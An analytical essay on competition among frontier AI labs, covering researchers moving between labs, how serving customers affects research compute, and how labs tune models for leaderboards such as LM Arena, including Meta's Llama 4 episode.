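Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School, with Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, studied star investment analysts who changed employers. *Can They Take It With Them?* reports that the analysts' performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. It fell most among those who moved alone or joined weaker firms. Analysts who moved between equally strong firms did worse for only two years, and those who joined stronger firms or took teammates along showed no significant fall.

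Analysts who do worse after moving often still cover the same companies for the same clients, so much of their earlier success must have come from their old firm. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes a similar result from American football. Wide receivers, who run complicated plays with teammates, did worse after changing teams, while punters, who mostly kick the ball, did not. An AI researcher is more like a receiver, because a large experiment depends on colleagues' code, data and computing systems.

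Hiring a star can also hurt colleagues' performance. A study of financial analysts, described by IESE Insight, found that the know-how a star brought did not make up for the resources the star took from existing staff. The Economist cites research showing that practice areas in British law firms that hired a star did worse the next year than those that didn't. In American biotech firms, though, stars who collaborated made their colleagues more productive.

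All these studies measure how well people perform, not what they pass on. A researcher who gets less done in a new lab can still warn it against running a $10 million experiment. So the studies are better evidence that a lab may overpay for a star researcher than that know-how stays behind when researchers move.

### Who has moved where

Two companies have studied recent movement between AI labs. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many recruits were still at each lab two years after joining.

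| Lab | Hires for each departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 64% (whole company) |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |

Google DeepMind still hires more people than it loses, but by a smaller margin than in the second quarter of 2023, when it hired about 12 for each departure. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Some of the others started companies. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop.

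Most moves between the leading labs have been to Anthropic. In May 2025 SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely for DeepMind. SignalFire acknowledges that some of this is to be expected, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. OpenAI has lost fairly few people. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, puts the number of researchers and engineers who left OpenAI for Anthropic or Meta over the previous year at about 50.

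The best-known moves came in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and was co-leading Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. Within a day of that news, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was joining Anthropic (Singh, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, Reuters, 2026). According to Nolan, two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper. In July Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, announced that she was leaving because of exhaustion. Two days later she had reportedly joined OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026).

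Several of these people moved in groups, which Groysberg's results suggest is the best way to keep up performance after changing employers. In January 2026 a group of researchers left Thinking Machines within days of one another, and Fortune (2026) reported that Lia Guy was among those going to OpenAI. Researchers who leave DeepMind for Anthropic are joining a lab with better models, and Groysberg's analysts also kept up their performance when they moved to a stronger firm. People who left OpenAI for Meta in 2025 were moving to a weaker lab, though many had former colleagues there.

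Rapid growth also makes AI labs unlike the banks Groysberg studied. If Anthropic's technical staff grew by 152 per cent in the past year, at least 60 per cent of them joined during that year. A newcomer then has fewer established teams to join, and most of their colleagues are also new.

More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's large technology companies within a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Some joined rivals, while others founded start-ups or moved to older industries. Seed, ByteDance's main AI research team, lost nearly 70 specialists. About 30 joined Tencent, and a smaller group went to Alibaba. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of China's best models, lost far fewer people.

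### Catching up and moving ahead

When know-how spreads from the leading lab to a follower, the gap between them narrows, but the best model doesn't necessarily improve. Suppose Alder, the leader of our two invented labs, uses ten good methods and Birch uses eight. If Alder already has all eight, a researcher who takes the missing two to Birch only helps Birch catch up. But if two of Birch's methods are new to Alder, the labs have twelve between them, and a researcher moving in either direction could give one lab all twelve, which would advance the frontier.

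A new hire can also advance the frontier by saving the leading lab from repeating a rival's mistakes. Suppose Alder is the leader, and three of every ten experiments it runs repeat failures that Birch has already had. A hire from Birch who knows about all three lets Alder replace them, so it runs ten useful experiments instead of seven. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the number of useful experiments, Alder speeds up by about 20 per cent. That is an upper limit, because one person rarely knows about every failure.

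News of a failure can mislead, too. Suppose, as before, that an idea has a 40 per cent chance of being sound, and that a lab that tries a sound idea has a 50 per cent chance of making it work. If Birch tries the idea and fails, the chance that it is sound drops only to 25 per cent, so Alder would still have a one in eight chance of making it work. A recruit who says "we tried that" saves Alder an experiment, but sometimes steers it away from a sound idea.

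Most of the documented cases involve followers catching up. Noam Shazeer returned to Google in 2024 after several years at a start-up, and IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* reports that many people credited him with helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT. 智能涌现 describes a main contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 who moved to Moonshot and worked on its K3 model's coding abilities, an area that was Z.ai's own strength. Moonshot was still well behind the leader in late October 2026, so even if he made a large difference, he helped a follower.

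ByteDance is a stronger case. In 2024 it hired Zhou Chang, who had led work at Alibaba on models that handle images and video as well as text. 智能涌现 credits him with a quick breakthrough that laid the foundations for Seedance, ByteDance's video model. A follower that gains a popular product this way may be doing more than copying. But video models compete separately from the leading chatbots, and ByteDance might have made the same progress a little later without him.

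Anthropic offers the best evidence that staff moves can change who leads. Its founders came from OpenAI with experience of training large models, and in early 2024 its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead. Anthropic kept hiring people from OpenAI and DeepMind, and by November 2026 it had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. Its recruits may have combined ideas that no other lab had in one place. But researchers also like to join a lab they expect to win, so the hiring may have been as much a result of Anthropic's success as a cause of it. It is also impossible to tell whether the founders would have reached the same point sooner at OpenAI.

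Jumper knows far more about proteins than most people who build chatbots, but DeepMind could already have combined his expertise with theirs before he moved to Anthropic. Nolan notes that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold paper's authors during the previous year, some of them to Gemini projects. Thirteen of the 29 authors have now left. The move could still speed up these researchers' work if Anthropic gives them more freedom or more computing power.

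There is no public case of a leading lab skipping experiments because they had failed at a rival, and one would be hard to find because outsiders can't see which experiments a lab decides not to run. Anthropic is in a position to do this because it hires people who know what DeepMind and OpenAI have tried. Few of its own people leave, so rivals have little chance to learn its methods by hiring its staff, and know-how has probably been flowing into the leading lab more than out of it.

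DeepMind does not seem to have lost its know-how when researchers left. Between late October and mid-November 2026, after all these departures, it narrowed its gap to the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Much of the work on the models behind that gain may have been done before the summer, so any damage could still appear later.

Some companies poach researchers more to weaken a rival than to learn from it. An employee of one large Chinese company told 36Kr that the company had listed a competitor's ten most important people and tried to hire all of them. If they refused, it encouraged them to found start-ups and offered to help find investors. Someone who leaves for an unrelated start-up takes know-how out of the frontier labs. ByteDance protects itself by keeping two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a rival hires the other,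 but this means paying for overlapping work.

### What slows the spread

Garden leave keeps departing employees on the payroll while preventing them from working for anyone else. Labs can combine it with non-compete clauses, and Fortune (2025) reported that rival labs were using strict ones to keep elite researchers. California would not enforce these clauses against someone who works there, but British courts can enforce reasonable ones, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Weng reportedly moved in two days. A six-month wait would make much of a recipe out of date, because the median top model since 2024 has led for only about seven weeks, but judgement about which experiments are worth running stays useful longer.

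A company can also sue. Most American states, including California, have adopted a version of the same model law, which protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Departing employees may use their general skills and industry knowledge, but not their old employer's secrets. The old employer has to prove that the new one misused them, which is much easier when someone has copied files than when a researcher has only advised a new lab against an experiment.

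Lawsuits can still frighten people who are thinking of leaving. In January 1997 eleven programmers left the database company Informix for its competitor Oracle, and Informix sued each of them the next day. Gilson was more worried about the legal doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a court restrict someone's new job because the work would inevitably reveal the old employer's secrets. He warned that it would let judges impose non-compete clauses that the employee had never signed.

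Labs can also share less of their research. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and begun to hold back some strategically sensitive work on generative AI for six months. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, says that DeepMind lost more staff over the same period, and his researchers think the new rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. If so, the rules drove out some of the researchers who knew about the unpublished work. But a researcher who changes jobs takes that knowledge to only one lab, while a published paper reaches all of them. Rivalry can therefore increase moves between labs and still leave most labs knowing less about each other's work.

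## Does the fight for customers take resources from frontier research?

A lab's researchers have to share its chips with its customers, and research and serving customers also compete for engineers. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist before he co-founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that his rivals had earmarked much of their money for inference. A lab with a product also needs many engineers and salespeople, and its researchers have to spend time on product features.

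Serving customers takes compute that labs could use for frontier research, but customers also pay for chips. Whether competition for customers slows the frontier depends on how much compute customers use and how much their payments buy.

### How labs divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so research took 74 per cent of the combined amount. For 2025, Epoch AI puts the split at roughly even.

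OpenAI's audited accounts point to a smaller shift. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025 and $6.0 billion for serving customers, so research received 64 per cent of the total. These figures may differ from Epoch AI's estimate because they cover only payments to Microsoft, and OpenAI also rents from other cloud companies. A company also has some freedom in choosing which budget covers free users' questions.

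Customers took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024 on both Epoch AI's figures and the accounts. If OpenAI had kept its 2024 split with the chips it had in 2025, its researchers would have had 47 per cent more compute on Epoch AI's figures, or 16 per cent more on the accounts. If research speed rises with the square root of compute (a parallelisation exponent of one half), OpenAI's research would have gone 21 or 7 per cent faster. But OpenAI might not have had those chips without its customers. Its spending on research compute roughly doubled that year, even though research's share fell.

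| Lab | Period | Research share of compute spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 74% | $3.7 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 50–64% | $13.1 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | $4.6 billion |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 79% | $53 million |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | 95% | $27 million |

Labs that sold little put nearly all their compute into research, a much larger share than labs with many customers did. Epoch AI took the MiniMax and Z.ai figures from the companies' stock-exchange filings, and based Anthropic's share on press reports of its projections.

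Anthropic broke this pattern in 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, more than three times its revenue in all of 2025. Yet according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. Customers had taken about 40 per cent in 2025. The figures for the two years come from different documents, which may define research differently. On these figures, Anthropic spent more than $4.4 billion on research compute in six months, compared with the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent in all of 2025.

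### When the market changes research plans

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier generation had taken far more compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a new method and a shortage of time.

Until late 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training much more useful. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget.

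OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more data and several more months. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. Smaller models are also cheaper to serve to customers, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model on the outputs of a large one.

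Competition seems to have changed what OpenAI trained and when, without cutting its research budget. Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's motives from outside the company. If it is right, competition brought a better model to the public sooner but may also have delayed a larger one.

In December 2025, under pressure from Google, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI moved people to work on the chatbot's speed, reliability and personalisation, as Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI's 'code red' forces slowdown in health AI agents* describes.

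The people OpenAI moved to work on ChatGPT came mostly from other products. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the company would delay advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Bloomberg described the delayed agents more broadly as autonomous agents, which sounds more like frontier work. Altman told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, was already beating Google's latest Gemini, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*. There is little sign that OpenAI stopped frontier research to improve its chatbot. The delays postponed some revenue that could have funded later research, though OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT within a few months.

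xAI made a larger change in 2026, when it agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025, and the price at up to $15 billion a year. xAI had never set a record on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic had set several. The world gained no chips from the deal, but a lab that was behind gave up research capacity to one at the frontier, which could pay for it because its sales were growing so fast. xAI is replacing the lost capacity by expanding the second data centre.

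### Who pays for the research?

OpenAI's revenue has not yet covered any of its research spending. In 2025 it took in $13.1 billion. It spent $7.5 billion on serving customers and other direct costs of sales, and another $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, which left nothing for the $19.2 billion it spent on research and development. The pattern was much the same in 2024, on a smaller scale.

Spending on sales and marketing rose fivefold between the two years, while research spending rose about two and a half times. The $5.7 billion was more than half of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research. Some of the sales and marketing money brought in people who had never used a chatbot, but some probably won or kept customers who would otherwise have used Claude or Gemini, and that part did not advance the frontier.

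OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that it was on course to spend $45 billion more than it brought in. Investors are still covering that gap, partly because OpenAI has customers. They would hardly have put so much money into a lab that nobody used.

Anthropic changed much faster. By 2026 its revenue was well above its compute bill, and Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". The table uses OpenAI's accounts, Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, and the figures from Anthropic's share-sale filing given in *Anthropic*, Sacra's profile for investors.

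| Lab | Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $3.7 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.54 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | $17.2 billion (Microsoft only) | $0.76 |
| Anthropic | January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.77 |

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. Customers were paying for the research in that period.

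Anthropic's financial position is less secure than it looks. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also owes $69.8 billion under its contracts in the year from October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these fixed bills would put heavy pressure on its profits if demand slowed. A fall in demand would at first leave more chips free for research, since Anthropic would have to pay for them anyway, but it would also take away the money for buying more compute later.

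Price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, money that could have bought research compute. But companies often use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Sacra says they move work to whichever is best at a task after each release. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to people liking its models less than OpenAI's. A lab that neglects research to chase customers will therefore lose customers, at least among businesses that compare models carefully. People who use a free chatbot out of habit put much less pressure on labs to keep up their research.

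### When does product work pay for itself?

Imagine a lab with 100 units of compute that it could spend entirely on research, this year and next. Instead it uses some of them to serve customers this year, and spends what it earns on extra research compute next year. As before, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of research compute. If the lab gives up 20 units and each brings back one unit, it does research with 80 units this year and 120 next year:

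√80 + √120 = 8.94 + 10.95 = 19.90

Without customers, the lab would have made √100 + √100 = 20 units of progress. With them, it used the same total compute but made slightly less progress, because losing 20 units of compute slows research more than gaining 20 speeds it up. To break even, the lab has to gain 1.11 units of compute for each unit it uses on customers.

| Units given up this year | Units each must bring back to break even | Two-year progress if each brings back 1 | Two-year progress if each brings back 2.8 |
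|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 99.9 | 104 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 99.5 | 107 |
| 33 | 1.20 | 98.6 | 110 |
| 50 | 1.34 | 96.6 | 113 |

The last two columns set a lab without customers at 100. They roughly match OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in early 2026.

After $5.7 billion of sales and marketing, OpenAI had $7.3 billion left from its $13.1 billion of revenue, or about 98 cents for each dollar of the $7.5 billion it spent on serving customers. Because customers took between 36 and 50 per cent of its compute, it needed about $1.20 to $1.35 per dollar to break even on research progress. On sales alone, product work reduced OpenAI's progress over the two years by about 2 to 4 per cent in this model. But another $2 billion to $3 billion would have been enough to break even, and investors covered an operating loss of $20.9 billion that year. If at least a seventh of that money came because OpenAI had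 so many users, customers funded more research than they displaced.

Anthropic did much better. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was $0.7 billion, so it spent $17.0 billion in all, including $8.9 billion on compute. Subtracting all non-compute expenses, including researchers' salaries, from revenue leaves $8.3 billion. Anthropic spent less than $3.0 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that compute returned at least about $2.80 after those other expenses.

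These figures are averages, and each additional chip may bring in less revenue than the one before. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by about $4.3 billion. If all the extra compute had gone to customers, each extra dollar spent on it would have brought in only $1.25, before any other costs. The price of next year's chips matters just as much. Epoch AI says AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective a year, which would turn OpenAI's 98 cents into $1.27 worth of compute. But in 2026 the rental price of a chip-hour rose by around 30 per cent, which would have cut the 98 cents to 75 cents' worth.

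A lab can also lose the race while it waits for any gains in the second year. In the example, giving up 33 units slows a lab's research by 18 per cent in the first year. A rival with patient investors would be ahead that year, so a lab that cares mostly about being first may serve fewer customers than this arithmetic implies it should.

### Labs with richer parents, and labs with few customers

Advertising funds Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, so they don't depend on selling chatbots, but they compete for chips with the rest of their companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it says half goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's compute, including the compute for serving Gemini to cloud customers. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put about half of Meta's chips on frontier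 AI and half on the systems that choose posts and ads for its apps. Meta then gave frontier AI priority.

When Meta moves a chip from ranking advertisements to training models, the frontier labs together gain a chip, just as Alder gained units by taking them from other AI work. Google's choice is more awkward because its cloud business has agreed to supply Anthropic with at least $121 billion of computing. Some of the chips that DeepMind could use will therefore go to the lab that was ahead of it in November 2026. Google may prefer this to using the chips for DeepMind's research, since it earns money from the deal and owns part of Anthropic.

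A lab with few customers can devote most of its compute budget to research and still spend far less on it than a larger lab. Z.ai put 95 per cent of its compute spending into research in the first half of 2025, but that came to $183 million. OpenAI paid Microsoft about that much for research compute every six days that year. Z.ai's research compute cost nearly seven times its revenue, so it too relied on investors, and it had fewer customers to help attract them.

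SSI had no product. Sutskever said that once rivals had paid for inference and product work, the difference in research compute was much smaller than it looked. It was still large, since OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft in 2025 alone were more than three times the $3 billion that SSI had raised in total. With the same exponent and equally good ideas, SSI would move at about 31 per cent of OpenAI's pace if it spent $1 billion a year on research compute.

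Sutskever's better argument is that OpenAI divides its research among many projects and kinds of model, while a small lab can concentrate on one idea. Proving an idea can take little compute. The 2012 image-recognition model AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people only learned how good the transformer was by testing it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. He also accepted that building the very best system takes much more compute, and the best system sets the frontier.

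Patel's other objection was that a lab without users doesn't find out where its models fail. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, noticed faults and corrected them. User reports can help research, but they don't always identify the faults that hold back the frontier. After GPT-5's release, users complained that it felt cold and was too cautious, and OpenAI spent part of that autumn making it warmer. Sutskever said that even SSI would release its system gradually, and might start selling sooner if progress took longer than he hoped.

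## Does competing for leaderboard places misdirect effort?

Labs also compete for places on public rankings, which customers, journalists and investors use to judge who is ahead. A lab may learn to score well without making its model more capable. The people and chips it uses for that are not available for its other research, so the frontier slows unless the work also improves the model.

### How the rankings work

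Most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Anyone can rerun the test and compare results. But the questions circulate online, so a model may have seen the answers in training, and a lab can train on similar questions.

LM Arena, the ranking based on people's votes, started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, s, and assumes that:

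chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two votes in three. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a points scale like the one in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and 20 points about 53 per cent.

A lab can't memorise the answers to questions that visitors haven't asked yet, but some questions are repeated. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.3 per cent of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The bigger weakness is that nobody checks whether the winning reply is correct. Surge AI, which sells human feedback to labs, says the fastest ways to climb the ranking include longer replies, heavy formatting, emojis and flattery.

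### Picking the best of many versions

Singh and colleagues examined about two million votes cast on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model under code names, then released the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March, and academic labs tested none.

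Testing many versions raises the top score even if they are all equally good, because each rating depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. Suppose 27 versions have the same true strength, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of the ratings fall within 10 points of the truth. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high.

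| Versions tested | False gain of the best one | False gain after as many new votes again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

The last column assumes that Arena collects as many votes on the chosen version after its release as it did in testing, and combines the two sets. The new votes were not used to choose the version, so adding them halves the false gain.

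An Arena rating can realistically be off by 10 points. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, or roughly two standard errors. Four other models ranked between the two copies. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 38 points apart with nine models between them.

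Arena replied that the two copies' margins overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose the highest of many ratings benefits from noise. Arena's argument about the size of the effect was better. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points, and a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for testing ten. Arena pointed out that these numbers depend on how widely the simulated ratings vary, which the researchers chose. Arena's own analysis found that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain implies a standard error of about five points, half the one in the table. Luck alone therefore probably adds 10 to 20 points for a short time and much less later.

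If voters truly prefer one of the 27 versions, private testing will find it, and it will keep its rating. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models, but the version voters like best may not be the most capable.

Labs can also learn what voters like from the requests their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of votes. Most of the gap comes from definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, and their two groups of open models together received 38.6 per cent.

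To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena requests, and also tested all three versions on MMLU.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
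| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena's data more than doubled the win rate. It did not improve exam knowledge, though it did little harm to it. Arena objected that an AI judge chose the winners, so the result is weak evidence about human voters. The objection has some merit, but rankings on these 500 requests closely match those from human votes.

Both sides have a commercial stake in the ranking. Many of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in it. Arena sells detailed test results to labs and other companies. That business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

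### What Meta did with Llama 4

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it gave an LM Arena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it dropped to fifth when Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of replies, and that the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

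In the more than 2,000 votes that Arena published, the experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and many emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Tuning for voters had put the experimental version in Arena's top two, but the released model ranked 15th of 101 at the time on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which doesn't use votes, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

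Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving Meta to launch his own start-up, but his account fits what Arena had found.

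Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 2026, a company that gets a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs. Any company may still test several versions privately, but Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

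Meta gained a few days of good publicity, and within three months Mark Zuckerberg announced a new team. The episode probably did little to slow the frontier, because Meta was behind the leading labs and the people and chips it used for its 27 versions were not advancing the best models.

### How much effort do leaderboards take?

Tuning a finished model for voters is cheap. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training a model cost about $2 million before reasoning models arrived. If 27 versions each cost that much, the total would be $54 million, about 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, losing that much would slow research by about half a per cent. The true cost is probably lower, since versions can share most of their training and a lab usually has several candidates anyway. But post-training has since become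 more expensive, and the people who do it often also work on reasoning models, so their time may be worth more than the chips.

Some of the tuning only changes which lab ranks first for a few days. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and a new version of Gemini took it back the next day. Neither company can have done much new research in that week. Singh and colleagues argue that a lab could hardly retake first place so quickly without testing several versions at once.

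Research would slow far more if labs chose their projects to please voters. A lab that devoted a tenth of its experiments to pleasing voters, and learned nothing else from them, would slow its research by about 5 per cent. If it devoted a quarter, the slowdown would be 13 per cent. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks something like this has happened. In a passage that Surge AI quotes, he wrote that some teams had focused on LM Arena and were "not getting better models overall but better LM Arena models".

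The leading labs' records suggest that competing for leaderboard places has done limited damage. In April 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on LM Arena, according to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025). That month it was also the most used model on OpenRouter, where software developers pay for access to many companies' models. Anthropic's low ranking didn't stop it from attracting customers, and its models later led the frontier. OpenAI and Google took part in LM Arena much more heavily and also stayed at the frontier. If any of the three had devoted a large part of its research to winning LM Arena votes, it would probably have fallen behind the others.

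Leaderboard tuning weakens some of the evidence that followers are catching up. Raman and colleagues found that the gap on LM Arena narrowed, but part of that may come from followers learning what voters like, which is much easier than matching the leader's abilities.

### Do high scores carry over to real work?

The best models still make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, written in groups of four close variants. One asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less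 with pictures than with text.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that answers each question correctly 97 per cent of the time will get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time if its mistakes are independent. The researchers also built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Choosing questions this way makes models look less reliable than they are, just as choosing the best of 27 versions makes a model look better.

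Reliability matters for advancing the frontier as well as for customers. An AI agent doing a 30-step research job has to get every step right, or at least notice its mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time would finish without a mistake only about 40 per cent of the time. If labs work on the hardest questions because those attract headlines, and neglect simple mistakes, their models may be less useful for research than their scores suggest.

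Models also have plenty of room to improve on new tests of professional work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts wrote programming tasks for software the models had not worked on before, and seven models tried each task five times. Only 26 of the 699 model-task pairs earned full marks on all five attempts. The College Fix's *'Far from human level': AI models score below 25% on job tasks* (2026) reports similar results from Berkeley researchers who tested models on tasks from more than 50 industries.

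These low scores don't prove that labs had been gaming other tests, because the new tasks may be harder. Llama 4 is better evidence of gaming, because Arena compared two versions of one company's model on the same ranking.

### When a shared test speeds up research

Competition over scores has also produced some of the fastest progress in AI. From 2010 researchers competed each year on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 AlexNet, which used a neural network, had an error rate of 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. Most computer-vision researchers had been using other methods, but within a few years nearly all had switched to neural networks. They could see from one table of results that the new approach worked, without each having to test it against the old ones.

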